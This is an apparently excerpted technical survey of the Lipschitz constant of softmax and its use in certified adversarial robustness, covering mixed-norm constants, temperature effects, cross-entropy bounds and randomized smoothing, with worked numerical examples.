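*On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) derives the same matrix by differentiating the log-sum-exp function, (1/λ)·log(exp(λx_1) + ... + exp(λx_n)), twice. This function is a smooth approximation of the maximum, and softmax is its gradient, so the matrix is symmetric. Each row sums to zero because adding the same number to every score leaves the outputs unchanged.

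### The proof that the constant is at most λ/2

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) starts with l-infinity, where the induced norm of the Jacobian is its largest absolute row sum. With λ = 1, the diagonal entry in row i contributes s_i(1 − s_i). The other entries contribute s_i times the sum of the other outputs, which is also s_i(1 − s_i) because the outputs add up to 1. The absolute row sum is therefore 2s_i(1 − s_i), which is at most 1/2 because s_i(1 − s_i) never exceeds 1/4. The Jacobian is symmetric, so its absolute column sums equal its absolute row sums, and the l1 norm is also at most 1/2.

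An interpolation inequality extends the bound to every p in between. For any matrix A,

‖A‖_p ≤ ‖A‖_1^(1/p) · ‖A‖_∞^(1 − 1/p).

For p = 2, this is the quick upper bound given earlier for linear layers. The inequality is a special case of the Riesz–Thorin theorem, but Nair proves it directly:

1. Entry i of Av is at most Σ_j |A_ij|·|v_j| in absolute value.
2. Write |A_ij| as |A_ij|^(1 − 1/p) · |A_ij|^(1/p) and apply Hölder's inequality. The sum is then at most (Σ_j |A_ij|)^(1 − 1/p) · (Σ_j |A_ij|·|v_j|^p)^(1/p).
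3. Raise this to the power p. The first factor becomes a row sum to the power p − 1, which is at most ‖A‖_∞^(p − 1).
4. Add up the results for all rows. Each |v_j|^p now has the absolute sum of column j as its weight, which is at most ‖A‖_1. Hence ‖Av‖_p^p ≤ ‖A‖_∞^(p − 1) · ‖A‖_1 · ‖v‖_p^p, and the p-th root gives the inequality.

For softmax, both norms on the right are at most 1/2, so their product is at most (1/2)^(1/p) · (1/2)^(1 − 1/p) = 1/2. This holds at every input, so the global constant is at most 1/2. A general λ multiplies the Jacobian by λ, so the bound becomes λ/2.

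For l2 there is a shorter argument, which Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, uses. For any vector v and λ = 1,

vᵀJv = Σ_i s_i v_i² − (Σ_i s_i v_i)².

The right-hand side is the variance of a random number that equals v_i with probability s_i. Because J is symmetric and a variance is never negative, the spectral norm of J is the largest such variance over all unit vectors v. Numbers within a range of width R have a variance of at most R²/4, and the entries of a unit vector span at most √2, so the variance is at most 2/4 = 1/2. Wang calls the l2 constant classical. Nair's theorem also covers the other lp norms and identifies those in which softmax attains 1/2.

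### When softmax reaches 1/2

In l1 and l-infinity, the local constant is exactly 1/2 wherever one output equals 1/2. With ten classes, this happens for the scores (ln 9, 0, ..., 0), where the top output is 1/2 and the others are 1/18 each. If the top score rises by a tiny amount d and the others fall by d, the top output rises by d/2. This input change has size d in l-infinity, no matter how many scores change.

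For p strictly between 1 and infinity, every additional score that moves makes the input change longer. At the same ten-class output, the l2 constant is only 0.278. To come near 1/2 in l2, two classes must share almost all the probability. Suppose that two outputs are 1/2 − δ each and the other classes share the remaining 2δ. Raise one of the two scores and lower the other by the same amount. The weighted mean Σ_i s_i v_i is then zero, so the Jacobian simply multiplies each entry of the change by its output. The stretch is therefore exactly 1/2 − δ in every lp norm. (Nair's preprint gives 1/2 − 2δ(1 − δ) here, which is slightly too low, but the limit is the same.)

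With three or more classes, δ can be arbitrarily small but never zero, because softmax outputs are always positive. Nair proves that for these p, only the output (1/2, 1/2, 0, ..., 0), in some order, would give exactly 1/2, so softmax approaches the constant without reaching it. With two classes, there are no other outputs, and equal scores give exactly 1/2 in every norm. A journal version, *SoftMax Is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2026), states the same tightness results.

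In a numerical example with ten scores, Nair sets two to 0 and eight to −20. A step of length 0.0001 in the worst direction changes the softmax output by 0.49999995 times that length.

### The constant at a given output

The local constant depends on the scores only through the output s. In l1 and l-infinity, it is 2m(1 − m), where m is the largest entry of s. For s = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), this gives 2 · 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.42. In l2, the constant is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix given earlier. For the same s, one eigenvalue is zero and the other two solve t² − 0.46t + 0.042 = 0, so the largest is about 0.334.

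Softmax is much less sensitive when its output is confident. If the top probability is 0.99, the l-infinity constant is 2 · 0.99 · 0.01 = 0.0198, and by Nair's interpolation inequality no other lp constant is larger. Softmax is also insensitive when it spreads the probability evenly over many classes. With 1,000 classes, the uniform output has an l2 constant of 0.001 and an l-infinity constant of about 0.002. Softmax is most sensitive when two classes have similar probabilities and the rest have little.

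*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) bounds the local l2 constant without computing eigenvalues. If m is the largest softmax output and r the second largest, the constant lies between r and m(1 − m + r). For the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the bounds are 0.2 and 0.35, and the true value is 0.334. The upper bound is at most 2m(1 − m), because r is at most 1 − m.

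The improvement is large in practice. Yudin and colleagues compared the estimates on softmax outputs inside ViT-L, a large image transformer, as it processed ImageNet photographs. Their upper bound had a mean relative error of 3.5%, compared with 85% for 2m(1 − m). The top probability m is also an upper bound, but its mean relative error was about 2,000% because it stays near 1 for confident outputs while the true constant approaches zero.

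The local constant of softmax at one point does not bound the constant at other points. With two classes and a top probability of 0.99, the local constant is 0.0198 and the scores are ln 99, or about 4.6, apart. If the higher score falls by about 2.3 and the lower one rises by the same amount, the two outputs become equal and the local constant rises to 1/2. Using 0.0198 as a bound over a whole region therefore requires showing that the top probability stays at or above 0.99 throughout it.

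### Where the values 1 and 1/4 come from

Nair lists nine papers from 2017 to 2024 that take the l2 Lipschitz constant of softmax to be 1, and notes that authors often credit this value to Gao and Pavel. Gao and Pavel prove that softmax changes by at most λ times the change in its scores, both measured in l2. This upper bound is correct, but it is twice the smallest valid bound.

The proofs that give a bound of 1 start from the variance formula above. They drop the squared mean, which can only increase the expression, and then replace each s_i by 1. The remaining sum, Σ_i v_i², is 1 because v has length 1. Replacing s_i by 1 changes little only if one output is close to 1 and v lies mostly along that output's coordinate, but in that case the squared mean is nearly as large as the first term. For s = (0.99, 0.01) and v = (1, 0), the first term is 0.99 and the squared mean is 0.9801, so the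 variance is 0.0099.

Nair attributes the value 1/4 to *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (Xu et al., 2023), which builds a bound for a redesigned attention layer from the constants of the individual softmax outputs. The derivative of a single output s_i with respect to its own score is s_i(1 − s_i), which is at most 1/4, and this may be where the number came from. But 1/4 is too small to be an l2 Lipschitz constant for the whole output vector. Using it would halve the bound on how far the probabilities can move, so the resulting certified radius could be twice as large as the correct constant justifies.

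One small step produces all three values. If the two scores start equal at (0, 0) and move to (0.1, −0.1), the outputs change from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.55, 0.45).

| Norm | Change in scores | Change in outputs |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.2 | about 0.1 |
| l2 | 0.141 | about 0.071 |
| l-infinity | 0.1 | about 0.05 |

When the same norm measures the scores and the outputs, the output change is about half the score change. The ratio of output change to score change is about 1 if l-infinity measures the scores and l1 the outputs, and about 1/4 if l1 measures the scores and l-infinity the outputs. A Lipschitz constant of 1, 1/2 or 1/4 for softmax is therefore ambiguous unless both norms are given.

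The mixed constants for λ = 1 follow from the Jacobian:

- **From l1 to l-infinity: 1/4.** The largest change in any one output per unit of l1 change in the scores is the largest absolute entry of J. The diagonal entries s_i(1 − s_i) and the products s_i s_j are all at most 1/4.
- **From l2 to a single output: √2/4, or about 0.354.** The fastest change in output i is the l2 length of row i, which is s_i · √((1 − s_i)² + Σ_{j≠i} s_j²). The squares of the other outputs add up to at most (1 − s_i)², so the length is at most √2 · s_i(1 − s_i), and hence at most √2/4.
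- **From l-infinity to l1: 1.** The worst change moves every score by the same amount d, some up and some down. If the classes whose scores rise have total probability S, the absolute changes in the outputs add up to 4S(1 − S)d for small d. This is at most d, and it equals d when S is 1/2.

One formula covers all such pairs. *Lipschitzness of the Softmax Function* (2025) proves that, with la measuring the scores and lb the outputs, the constant is

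λ · 2^(1/b − 1/a − 1).

The proof splits the effect of a change v into exchanges between pairs of classes. Let e_i be the vector with 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Then

Jv = λ Σ_{i<j} s_i s_j (v_i − v_j)(e_i − e_j).

Each vector e_i − e_j has an ℓ_b norm of 2^(1/b). The sum of s_i s_j |v_i − v_j| is at most a quarter of the difference between the largest and smallest entries of v, with equality when half of the probability is on the largest entry and half on the smallest. If v has an ℓ_a norm of 1, this difference is at most 2^(1 − 1/a). Multiplying the three factors gives the formula, and setting a = b gives a second proof of λ/2.

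| Norm for scores | Outputs in l1 | Outputs in l2 | Outputs in l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1/2 | 0.354 | 1/4 |
| l2 | 0.707 | 1/2 | 0.354 |
| l-infinity | 1 | 0.707 | 1/2 |

All nine values are tight for standard softmax, and an inverse temperature of λ multiplies each of them by λ. The right value for a classifier's certificate depends on how changes in the scores and probabilities are measured.

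### The effect of the inverse temperature

The global constant grows in proportion to λ, because a larger λ makes the transition between two competing classes steeper. With λ = 4, the constant is 2. In the limit as λ goes to infinity, softmax puts all the probability on the highest score and jumps when a different score becomes the highest, so no finite constant exists.

At a fixed input, a larger λ can reduce the local Lipschitz constant, because it also makes the output more confident. For two scores that differ by 1, the local constant is 0.39 at λ = 1 and 0.42 at λ = 2, but 0.14 at λ = 4 and about 0.0009 at λ = 10. The global constant rises from 0.5 to 5 over the same range. The local constant eventually falls because the steep part of the function narrows as λ grows, until it no longer includes this input.

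Nair's theorem implies that softmax never increases distances if λ ≤ 2, and that it is a contraction if λ < 2, meaning that it shrinks all distances by at least some fixed factor. Gao and Pavel's bound guarantees these properties only for λ ≤ 1 and λ < 1, respectively. The wider range matters when the output of softmax feeds back into its own scores, because a contraction has exactly one fixed point and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any start.

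Wang studies such a loop, x = softmax(β(Wx + b)), where x is a probability vector, β is the inverse temperature, and the matrix W and vector b turn the current probabilities into new scores. The loop could describe a population in which the appeal of each option depends on how many people have already chosen it. Wang proves that the loop has a single stable state if β times the spectral norm of W is below 2, where the norm is computed only for the part of W that acts on differences between probabilities. The older argument used 1 as the Lipschitz constant of softmax, so it required the product to be below 1.

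A two-option case shows that the threshold cannot be larger. Suppose each option's score is minus the other option's share, and let m be the difference between the two shares. The loop then reduces to m = tanh(βm/2). For β up to 2, the only solution is m = 0, an even split. At β = 3, there are also solutions with shares of about 93% and 7%, in either order, and the starting point determines which one the population reaches.

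Nair applies the same idea to two-player zero-sum games with payoff matrix A, where each player responds to the other through softmax with inverse temperature 1/τ. One round of responses involves A, its transpose Aᵀ and two softmax steps, so the round's lp Lipschitz constant is at most ‖A‖_p · ‖Aᵀ‖_p / (4τ²). The preprint then replaces ‖Aᵀ‖_p with ‖A‖_p and concludes that the responses converge in every lp norm if τ is greater than ‖A‖_p / 2.

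In general, that replacement is correct only for p = 2. The earlier example matrix, with rows (1, 2) and (0, 3), has l-infinity norm 3, but its transpose has l-infinity norm 5. The preprint's condition in l-infinity would be τ > 1.5, but the argument only supports τ > √15/2, or about 1.94. In l2 the condition is τ > 1.83, and the proof is sound. Wang's theorem for several players also gives convergence whenever τ exceeds half the spectral norm of A, which confirms the l2 condition.

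### What Nair measured

Nair also tested the constant on the score vectors that trained models pass to softmax. Nair added a small random perturbation of a chosen lp size to each vector, then divided the size of the output change by the size of the perturbation. Nair repeated this for several values of p and several perturbation sizes, and reported the largest ratio for each setting.

Most of the vectors came from attention layers, where softmax turns similarity scores between tokens into weights. To get these, Nair ran three sizes of image transformer, from 86 million to 632 million parameters, on 100 images from each of two datasets. Nair also ran two language models, GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, on 100 prompts each from HellaSwag and PIQA, two sets of questions about everyday situations. For a classifier's final softmax, Nair used the logits of a ResNet-50 on 25,000 images.

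No ratio exceeded 1/2. The largest ratios on PIQA were 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B and 0.4999 for GPT-2. The ratios for the image classifier's logits stayed well below 1/2.

Nair also perturbed the action scores of reinforcement-learning agents in two simple simulated tasks and varied λ. The ratios grew in proportion to λ. With two possible actions and λ = 4, the largest ratio was 1.9996, just under the bound of 2. Nair describes these values as averages over 25,000 states and several perturbations, but this one probably includes a maximum over directions. An average over random directions could hardly come so close to 2, because perturbations that shift both scores by similar amounts barely change the output.

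A single ratio of 0.4999 rules out 1/4 as a valid constant for the norm in which Nair measured it. It also shows that language models produce scores in the region where softmax is most sensitive, so the worst case is relevant in practice. A ratio above 1/2, beyond rounding error, would have revealed a mistake in the theorem.

However, these ratios cannot prove an upper bound, because they come from a limited sample. The lower ratios on images also don't show that those models have a smaller constant, since random perturbations rarely point in the worst direction when there are many scores. For example, when two of 100 classes share nearly all the probability equally, the local l2 constant is almost 1/2, but a random perturbation typically gives a ratio of about 0.05.

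Short vectors are much easier to test this way. In GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the second token of a prompt has just two scores. Some of the highest ratios may come from such positions. A maximum over all layers, positions and prompts also doesn't show how often softmax is that sensitive.

### Approximating the maximum

Lowering λ makes softmax less sensitive, but it also moves probability away from the highest-scoring option. In *Optimal Approximation*, Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020) studied how much of this tradeoff is unavoidable. They call any rule that assigns probabilities to d options based on their scores δ-approximate if the expected score of the chosen option is at most δ below the highest score.

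Softmax meets this condition with λ = log(d)/δ, so its constant in matching norms is log(d)/(2δ). For d = 1,000 options and δ = 0.1, λ is about 69 and the constant is about 34.5. At a fixed δ, the constant grows with log(d) because many poor options can together hold a lot of probability even if each has very little.

Epasto and colleagues construct an alternative to softmax whose Lipschitz constant does not grow with d in most pairs of norms. It sorts the values, discards every option more than δ below the best, and applies a linear map to the rest that depends on how many remain. Discarded options get a probability of exactly zero, which softmax never assigns. In l2, the alternative's constant is at most 4/δ when there are at least eight options.

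The alternative improves on softmax only for large d. With δ = 0.1, its bound is 40 for both 1,000 and 100,000 options, while the softmax constant rises from 34.5 to about 58. The two cross at about 3,000 options, although the alternative's true constant may be lower than its bound.

The comparison also depends on the norms. Epasto and colleagues prove that if the values are measured in l-infinity and the probabilities in l1, every δ-approximate rule has a constant of at least log₂(d)/(4δ). Softmax's constant for these norms is log(d)/δ, less than three times this lower bound, and no other δ-approximate rule can avoid the growth with d. The same is true if the probabilities are compared by their ratios, using Rényi divergence, instead of by their differences.

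Samakhoana and Grimmer (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing*, give a sharper result for log-sum-exp, the function whose gradient is softmax. With λ = 1, log-sum-exp is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most ln d, when all d scores are equal. Its gradient has a Lipschitz constant of 1 from l-infinity to l1. They prove that any convex function that is never below the maximum and has a gradient constant of at most 1 for these norms must somewhere exceed the maximum by at least about 0.8145 · ln d when d is large. For large d, no such function can therefore reduce log-sum-exp's largest error by more than about 20%.

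The best possible functions are known for two and three scores. Their largest gap is 0.5 instead of 0.69 for two scores, and 0.89 instead of 1.10 for three.

In l2, log-sum-exp is far from optimal as a smooth approximation of the maximum. Samakhoana and Grimmer cite their earlier work, which shows that a convex function whose gradient has an l2 Lipschitz constant of 1 can stay within 1/4 of the maximum for any number of scores. Log-sum-exp has the same gradient constant when λ = 2, but it can exceed the maximum of d scores by ln(d)/2, which is 3.45 for 1,000 scores. Subtracting half of that gap from the function centres the error, but it can still be off by 1.73, about seven times the 1/4 achieved by the other function.

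## Should a certificate be computed before or after softmax?

A certificate for the predicted class should use the logits. Softmax preserves their order, so the prediction can change only if a different logit becomes the largest. Running the margin calculation on the probabilities instead never gives a larger radius and often gives a much smaller one. Softmax matters when the guarantee concerns the probability itself, or when a method has to average outputs over random noise.

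### Comparing the two radii

For a network with two classes, an l2 Lipschitz constant of 1 and a logit margin of m, the margin certificate on the logits gives a radius of m/√2.

For the other route, treat the network and softmax as one function. Its two outputs are 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and 1/(1 + eᵐ), which differ by tanh(m/2). Softmax has an l2 constant of 1/2, so by the composition rule the combined function has a constant of at most 1/2. Dividing the new margin by √2 · 1/2 gives a radius of

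√2 · tanh(m/2).

Since tanh(t) is never larger than t for positive t, the probability radius is at most √2 · m/2 = m/√2, which is the logit radius. For m = 4, the logit radius is 2.83 and the probability radius is 1.36. Using a Lipschitz constant of 1 for softmax would halve the probability radius to 0.68. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the probability radius stays below √2 while the logit radius grows with the margin. At m = 10, the logit radius is 7.07 and the probability radius is 1.41.

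A certificate computed after softmax is much weaker because it is calculated as if the probability gap shrinks at softmax's steepest rate all the way to a tie. At m = 4, the local Lipschitz constant is only about 0.035.

With more than two classes, the probability radius can fall even further below the logit radius, because the gap between the top two probabilities is tanh(m/2) times their sum, which may be small. If one of 1,000 classes has a score of 4 and the others have 0, the top probability is only about 0.05. The probability radius is then 0.07, while the logit radius is still 2.83. The logit radius is also larger in every other lp norm, because softmax has the Lipschitz constant 1/2 in all of them.

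With an inverse temperature of λ, the probability gap becomes tanh(λm/2) and the softmax constant becomes λ/2, so for two classes the radius is √2 · tanh(λm/2)/λ. The table shows this radius for m = 4.

| Quantity used | Margin | Constant | Certified l2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, λ = 4 | 1.000 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Probabilities, λ = 1 | 0.964 | 0.5 | 1.36 |
| Probabilities, λ = 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.25 | 2.15 |
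| Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.05 | 2.79 |
| Logits | 4 | 1 | 2.83 |

As λ approaches zero, tanh(λm/2) approaches λm/2 and the radius approaches m/√2. Softmax is then almost linear between the current scores and a tie, so its actual slope there is close to its worst-case slope.

With n > 2 classes, a small λ does not fully recover the logit radius. As λ approaches 0, the outputs all approach 1/n and the probability radius approaches √2 · m/n, which is 2/n of the logit radius. For ten classes with scores (4, 0, ..., 0), this limit is 0.57, and the best choice of λ, about 0.8, gives only 1.24. The factor of 2/n arises because the certificate uses the global Lipschitz constant of softmax, λ/2, while the local constant near the uniform output is only about λ/n.

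If a system reports only probabilities, a user can still compute the better certificate. The difference between the logarithms of two softmax probabilities is λ times the difference between their logits, so dividing it by λ recovers the logit margin.

### How far can a reported confidence move?

Some applications use the probability as well as the predicted class, for example to send uncertain cases to a person. A Lipschitz constant can bound how far a perturbation moves that probability.

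The simplest bound uses the Lipschitz constant of a single softmax output, √2/4 ≈ 0.354, derived in the previous section. If the network has l2 Lipschitz constant L and the perturbation has length at most r, the confidence changes by at most 0.354 · L · r. For L = 1 and r = 36/255, this bound is about 0.05, so a confidence of 0.90 stays between 0.85 and 0.95.

A sharper bound follows from the log-odds of the class, ln(s_i/(1 − s_i)). In terms of the logits, this is

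x_i − ln(Σ_{j≠i} exp(x_j)).

The gradient of class i's log-odds with respect to the logits has a 1 in position i. Its other entries are minus the probabilities that softmax would assign to the other classes if class i were removed. Those probabilities add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1, and the gradient's length is at most √2. The log-odds therefore change by at most √2 · L · r, or λ times that bound for inverse temperature λ.

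A confidence of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.197. In the example above, the log-odds can move by at most 0.20 in either direction, so the confidence stays between 0.880 and 0.917. The same bound gives the radius within which the confidence is guaranteed to stay above a chosen minimum. For a minimum of 0.80, whose log-odds are 1.386, the radius is (2.197 − 1.386)/√2, or 0.57.

This bound is one case of a general rule for any performance measure, given by Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*. A perturbation of size ε moves the network's raw output by at most Lε, so the measure under attack can be no worse than its worst value over all outputs within Lε of the original output. They note that the bound is pessimistic, because the network may be unable to produce some of those outputs from any image near the original.

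Massena and colleagues apply the rule to networks that label every pixel of an image. Suppose that three correctly labelled pixels have separate certified l2 radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0, and that an attacker has a budget of 0.45. Checked separately, the first two labels could both change. But changing both at once would take a budget of at least √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, because the pixels share one output vector whose total movement is limited, so at most one label can change. For a whole image, the method sorts the pixels by radius, smallest first, and counts how many squared radii can be added before their sum exceeds the squared budget.

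### The Lipschitz constant of cross-entropy

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is −ln s_y, where s_y is the probability of the true class y. With λ = 1, it equals the log-sum-exp of the logits minus the true class's logit x_y. Softmax is the gradient of log-sum-exp, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is s − e_y, where e_y has a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. Its squared length is

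(1 − s_y)² + Σ_{j≠y} s_j² ≤ 2(1 − s_y)² < 2.

The inequality holds because the wrong classes' probabilities add up to 1 − s_y. The gradient's length approaches √2 when a single wrong class takes nearly all the probability, so the l2 Lipschitz constant of cross-entropy as a function of the logits is exactly √2. The constant is 1 with the l1 norm on the logits and 2 with the l-infinity norm.

Bounding softmax and the logarithm separately gives no finite bound, because the loss has no finite Lipschitz constant as a function of the probabilities. The slope of −ln s is −1/s, whose magnitude grows without limit as s approaches zero. Softmax's slope shrinks in proportion to s in the same region, which offsets this growth when the two functions are bounded together.

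For a network with constant L, a perturbation of length r can therefore raise the loss by at most √2 · L · r. This bound can be used as a certificate, because a loss below ln 2 means the true class has more than half of the probability. But with two classes, L = 1 and a logit margin of m = 4, the loss is 0.018 and the certified radius is (0.693 − 0.018)/√2, or 0.48. That is about a sixth of the radius computed from the logits, and it stays below 0.49 however large the margin is.

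The gradient s − e_y differs from softmax only by a fixed vector, so its l2 Lipschitz constant is also 1/2. Nair points out that this sharper value improves the step-size rules for gradient descent on objectives built from log-sum-exp. The usual safe step size is one divided by the gradient's Lipschitz constant, so the safe step size doubles from 1 to 2 for steps taken directly on the logits.

### Randomized smoothing as a Lipschitz statement

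The certificates so far need an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Randomized smoothing gets its bound from added noise instead, so it works for any base classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often. The guarantee applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier.

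Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier returns the most common class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed prediction stays the same within an l2 radius of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 1.16.

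Cohen and his co-authors found the radius by working out which base classifier would be the least robust for given probabilities. A more general result, which they credit to two later papers from 2019, turns it into a Lipschitz certificate. Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let p(x) be its average over noisy copies of x. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is (1/σ)-Lipschitz in l2, however abruptly h itself changes. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, give a proof that runs as follows:

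1. Choose a direction and let Z be the noise along it, in units of σ. By Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian averages, the slope of p in that direction is the average of Z · h, divided by σ.
2. For a given p, this average is largest when h is 1 for the highest values of Z and 0 for all others. Since h must average p, the cut-off is −Φ⁻¹(p).
3. The average of Z · h is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of p is therefore at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ.
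4. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two slopes cancels φ and leaves at most 1/σ.

Brau and colleagues derive the radius by setting h to 1 when the base classifier returns a given class and 0 otherwise. Each class k has a transformed score G_k = Φ⁻¹(p_k) with Lipschitz constant 1/σ, so the difference G_A − G_B has constant at most 2/σ. The pairwise margin certificate divides this difference by 2/σ, which gives exactly R. Any other class has a probability of at most p_B, so the certified radius against it is at least R.

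No radius larger than R is valid without further knowledge of the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues prove that if p_A + p_B is at most 1, then for every perturbation longer than R there is a base classifier with the same probabilities whose smoothed prediction changes. Their worst case, which is also the function h in step 2, is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. For a two-class linear classifier and an input at distance D from its boundary, p_A is Φ(D/σ), and the radius equals D for every σ.

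Applying Φ⁻¹ to a smoothed probability plays the same role as converting a softmax probability back to a logit. By step 3, a smoothed probability has a slope of at most 0.399/σ, reached at p = 1/2. A certificate that used this constant directly would give a radius of 1.25 · σ · (2p_A − 1) for two classes, which cannot exceed 1.25σ. In the example above, the radius would be 0.61 instead of 1.16. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) describes the same contrast between a radius that is linear in the top probability and one that grows without limit as that probability approaches 1.

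Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the usual procedure estimates it by sampling. It picks the top class with one set of noisy copies, then uses a second set to calculate a lower bound on p_A that fails with probability at most α. It replaces p_B with 1 − p_A, which can only reduce the radius. If α is 0.001 and all 10,000 copies in the second set agree, the lower bound is 0.9993 and the radius is 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the radius is 3.8σ. Sampling therefore limits the radius that smoothing can certify, and raising that limit takes many more evaluations of the network or more noise, which makes classification harder.

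### Votes, softmax or sparsemax

The theorem holds for any h between 0 and 1, so each noisy copy can contribute a probability for every class instead of a vote for one. Raw logits have no fixed range, so here they must pass through a map into that range before averaging. In their 2023 smoothing paper, Delattre and colleagues compare softmax with two other maps, the hard vote and sparsemax. A hard vote gives 1 to the top class and 0 to the others. Sparsemax returns the probability vector closest to the logits in l2 distance. It can assign exact zeros, and its l2 Lipschitz constant is 1, twice that of softmax.

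| Map | Output for logits (1.2, 0.8, 0) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Hard vote | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Sparsemax | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.4 |
| Softmax | (0.51, 0.34, 0.15) | 0.17 |

A hard vote gives the largest margin on a single copy, but not always the largest average margin. Averaging softmax probabilities gives a larger radius when the class wins by a lot and loses by a little. For example, with two classes and σ = 0.5, if the network gives class A a probability of 0.95 on 55% of the noisy copies and 0.45 on the rest, A's vote share is 0.55, for a radius of 0.06, while its average softmax probability is 0.725, for a radius of 0.30. Voting gives a larger radius when the class wins often but narrowly. If A has a probability of 0.6 on 90% of the copies and 0.2 on the rest, its vote share is 0.90, for a radius of 0.64, but its softmax average is 0.56, for a radius of only 0.08.

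The map also changes the sampling error. A vote is either 0 or 1, so it has the largest variance possible for a value between 0 and 1 with the same average. In the first example above, the variance is 0.25 for votes and 0.06 for softmax. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality limits the variance of a function with l2 constant K to σ²K² under the noise. If the network has constant L, one softmax output has a constant of at most √2/4 · L, so its variance is at most σ²L²/8. For σ = 0.5 and L = 1, this limit is about 0.03. The inequality gives no limit for a hard vote, which jumps at the decision boundary and so has no finite constant.

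A lower variance increases the radius only if the confidence interval takes it into account. Delattre and his co-authors use the empirical Bernstein inequality, which subtracts from the estimated average

√(2S · ln(2/α)/n) + 7 · ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where S is the variance in the sample and n is the number of copies. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, the subtraction is 0.021 for a variance of 0.25 and 0.006 for a variance of 0.01. The second term remains even if the variance is zero. It limits the radius to about 2.9σ, compared with 3.2σ for unanimous votes and the exact interval for vote counts. For very confident predictions, votes with the exact interval can therefore certify more.

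Their procedure tries all three maps at 50 temperatures t (where λ = 1/t) on a first set of noisy copies, keeps the combination with the largest radius after the correction, and certifies with a fresh set. They tested it on an existing system that denoises the image before an image transformer classifies it. With the best noise level for each radius, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 58.3% to 60.2% at radius 0.5, and from 29.9% to 32.4% at radius 1. On ImageNet, it rose from 51.6% to 53.9% at radius 1 and stayed at 36.0% at radius 1.5.

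The gains were larger under heavy noise. At σ = 1, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 rose from 33.1% to 43.2%, although both methods do better at that radius with less noise. These figures don't isolate the effect of the map, because the new method replaced both the baseline's hard votes and its exact interval. In a direct comparison of the maps on a single ImageNet image, with the same interval, softmax and sparsemax with a well-chosen temperature gave larger radii than hard votes.

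Choosing the map separately for each image also weakens the guarantee. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier that uses the map selected for the original image. If an attacker alters the image, the procedure may select a different map, which the certificate does not cover. Fixing one map and temperature for all images would avoid this problem.

The radius with separate values for p_A and p_B needs an interval for every class, because any class could be the true runner-up. Delattre and colleagues show in the 2025 paper that each interval must therefore use a failure probability of α/c, where α is the total failure probability and c is the number of classes, and that some earlier work divided α incorrectly. The algorithm printed in the 2023 paper uses α for each class. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, using α/c instead of α makes the main term of the Bernstein interval about 38% wider.

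The 2025 paper reduces this penalty by merging unlikely classes into one group, whose total probability is at least that of any member. A first sample determines the groups. On ImageNet, this typically leaves three to five groups instead of 1,000 classes, so each interval can use a much larger share of α. The grouping adds negligible computation.

A soft map also makes it possible to combine the two kinds of bound. The worst case for smoothing is a function that jumps from 0 to 1, which a base classifier with a known Lipschitz constant cannot do. If one class's probability has l2 constant K before smoothing, the 2023 paper proves that its constant afterwards is at most

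K · (2Φ(1/(2Kσ)) − 1).

The combined bound is below both K and 0.399/σ. With K = 4 and σ = 0.1, both are about 4, and the combined bound is 3.15. It is never more than 21% below the smaller of the two, so a radius computed from it is at most about 26% larger.

The 2025 paper extends the idea to the score Φ⁻¹(p), where the gain is largest for uncertain predictions and vanishes as p_A approaches 1. Applying it to a real network requires a local Lipschitz constant, which Delattre and colleagues only estimate in their experiments, by searching for the steepest slope. They therefore present the radii as approximations that help explain why smoothed classifiers withstand larger attacks than their certificates guarantee.

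## Why is multiplying layer constants loose, and how can the bound be tightened?

The product of the layer constants equals a network's true Lipschitz constant only if, at one input, every layer stretches a small change as much as it can and sends it in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Trained networks rarely come close to this. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites published comparisons in which the product bound is too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

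A network with two neurons is enough to show the problem. It computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals x for every x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer turns x into (x, −x) and has an l2 constant of √2. ReLU has a constant of 1. The last layer subtracts the second entry from the first, which gives another √2, so the product bound is 2. In l1 and l-infinity, one linear layer has a constant of 2 and the other has 1, so the product is again 2.

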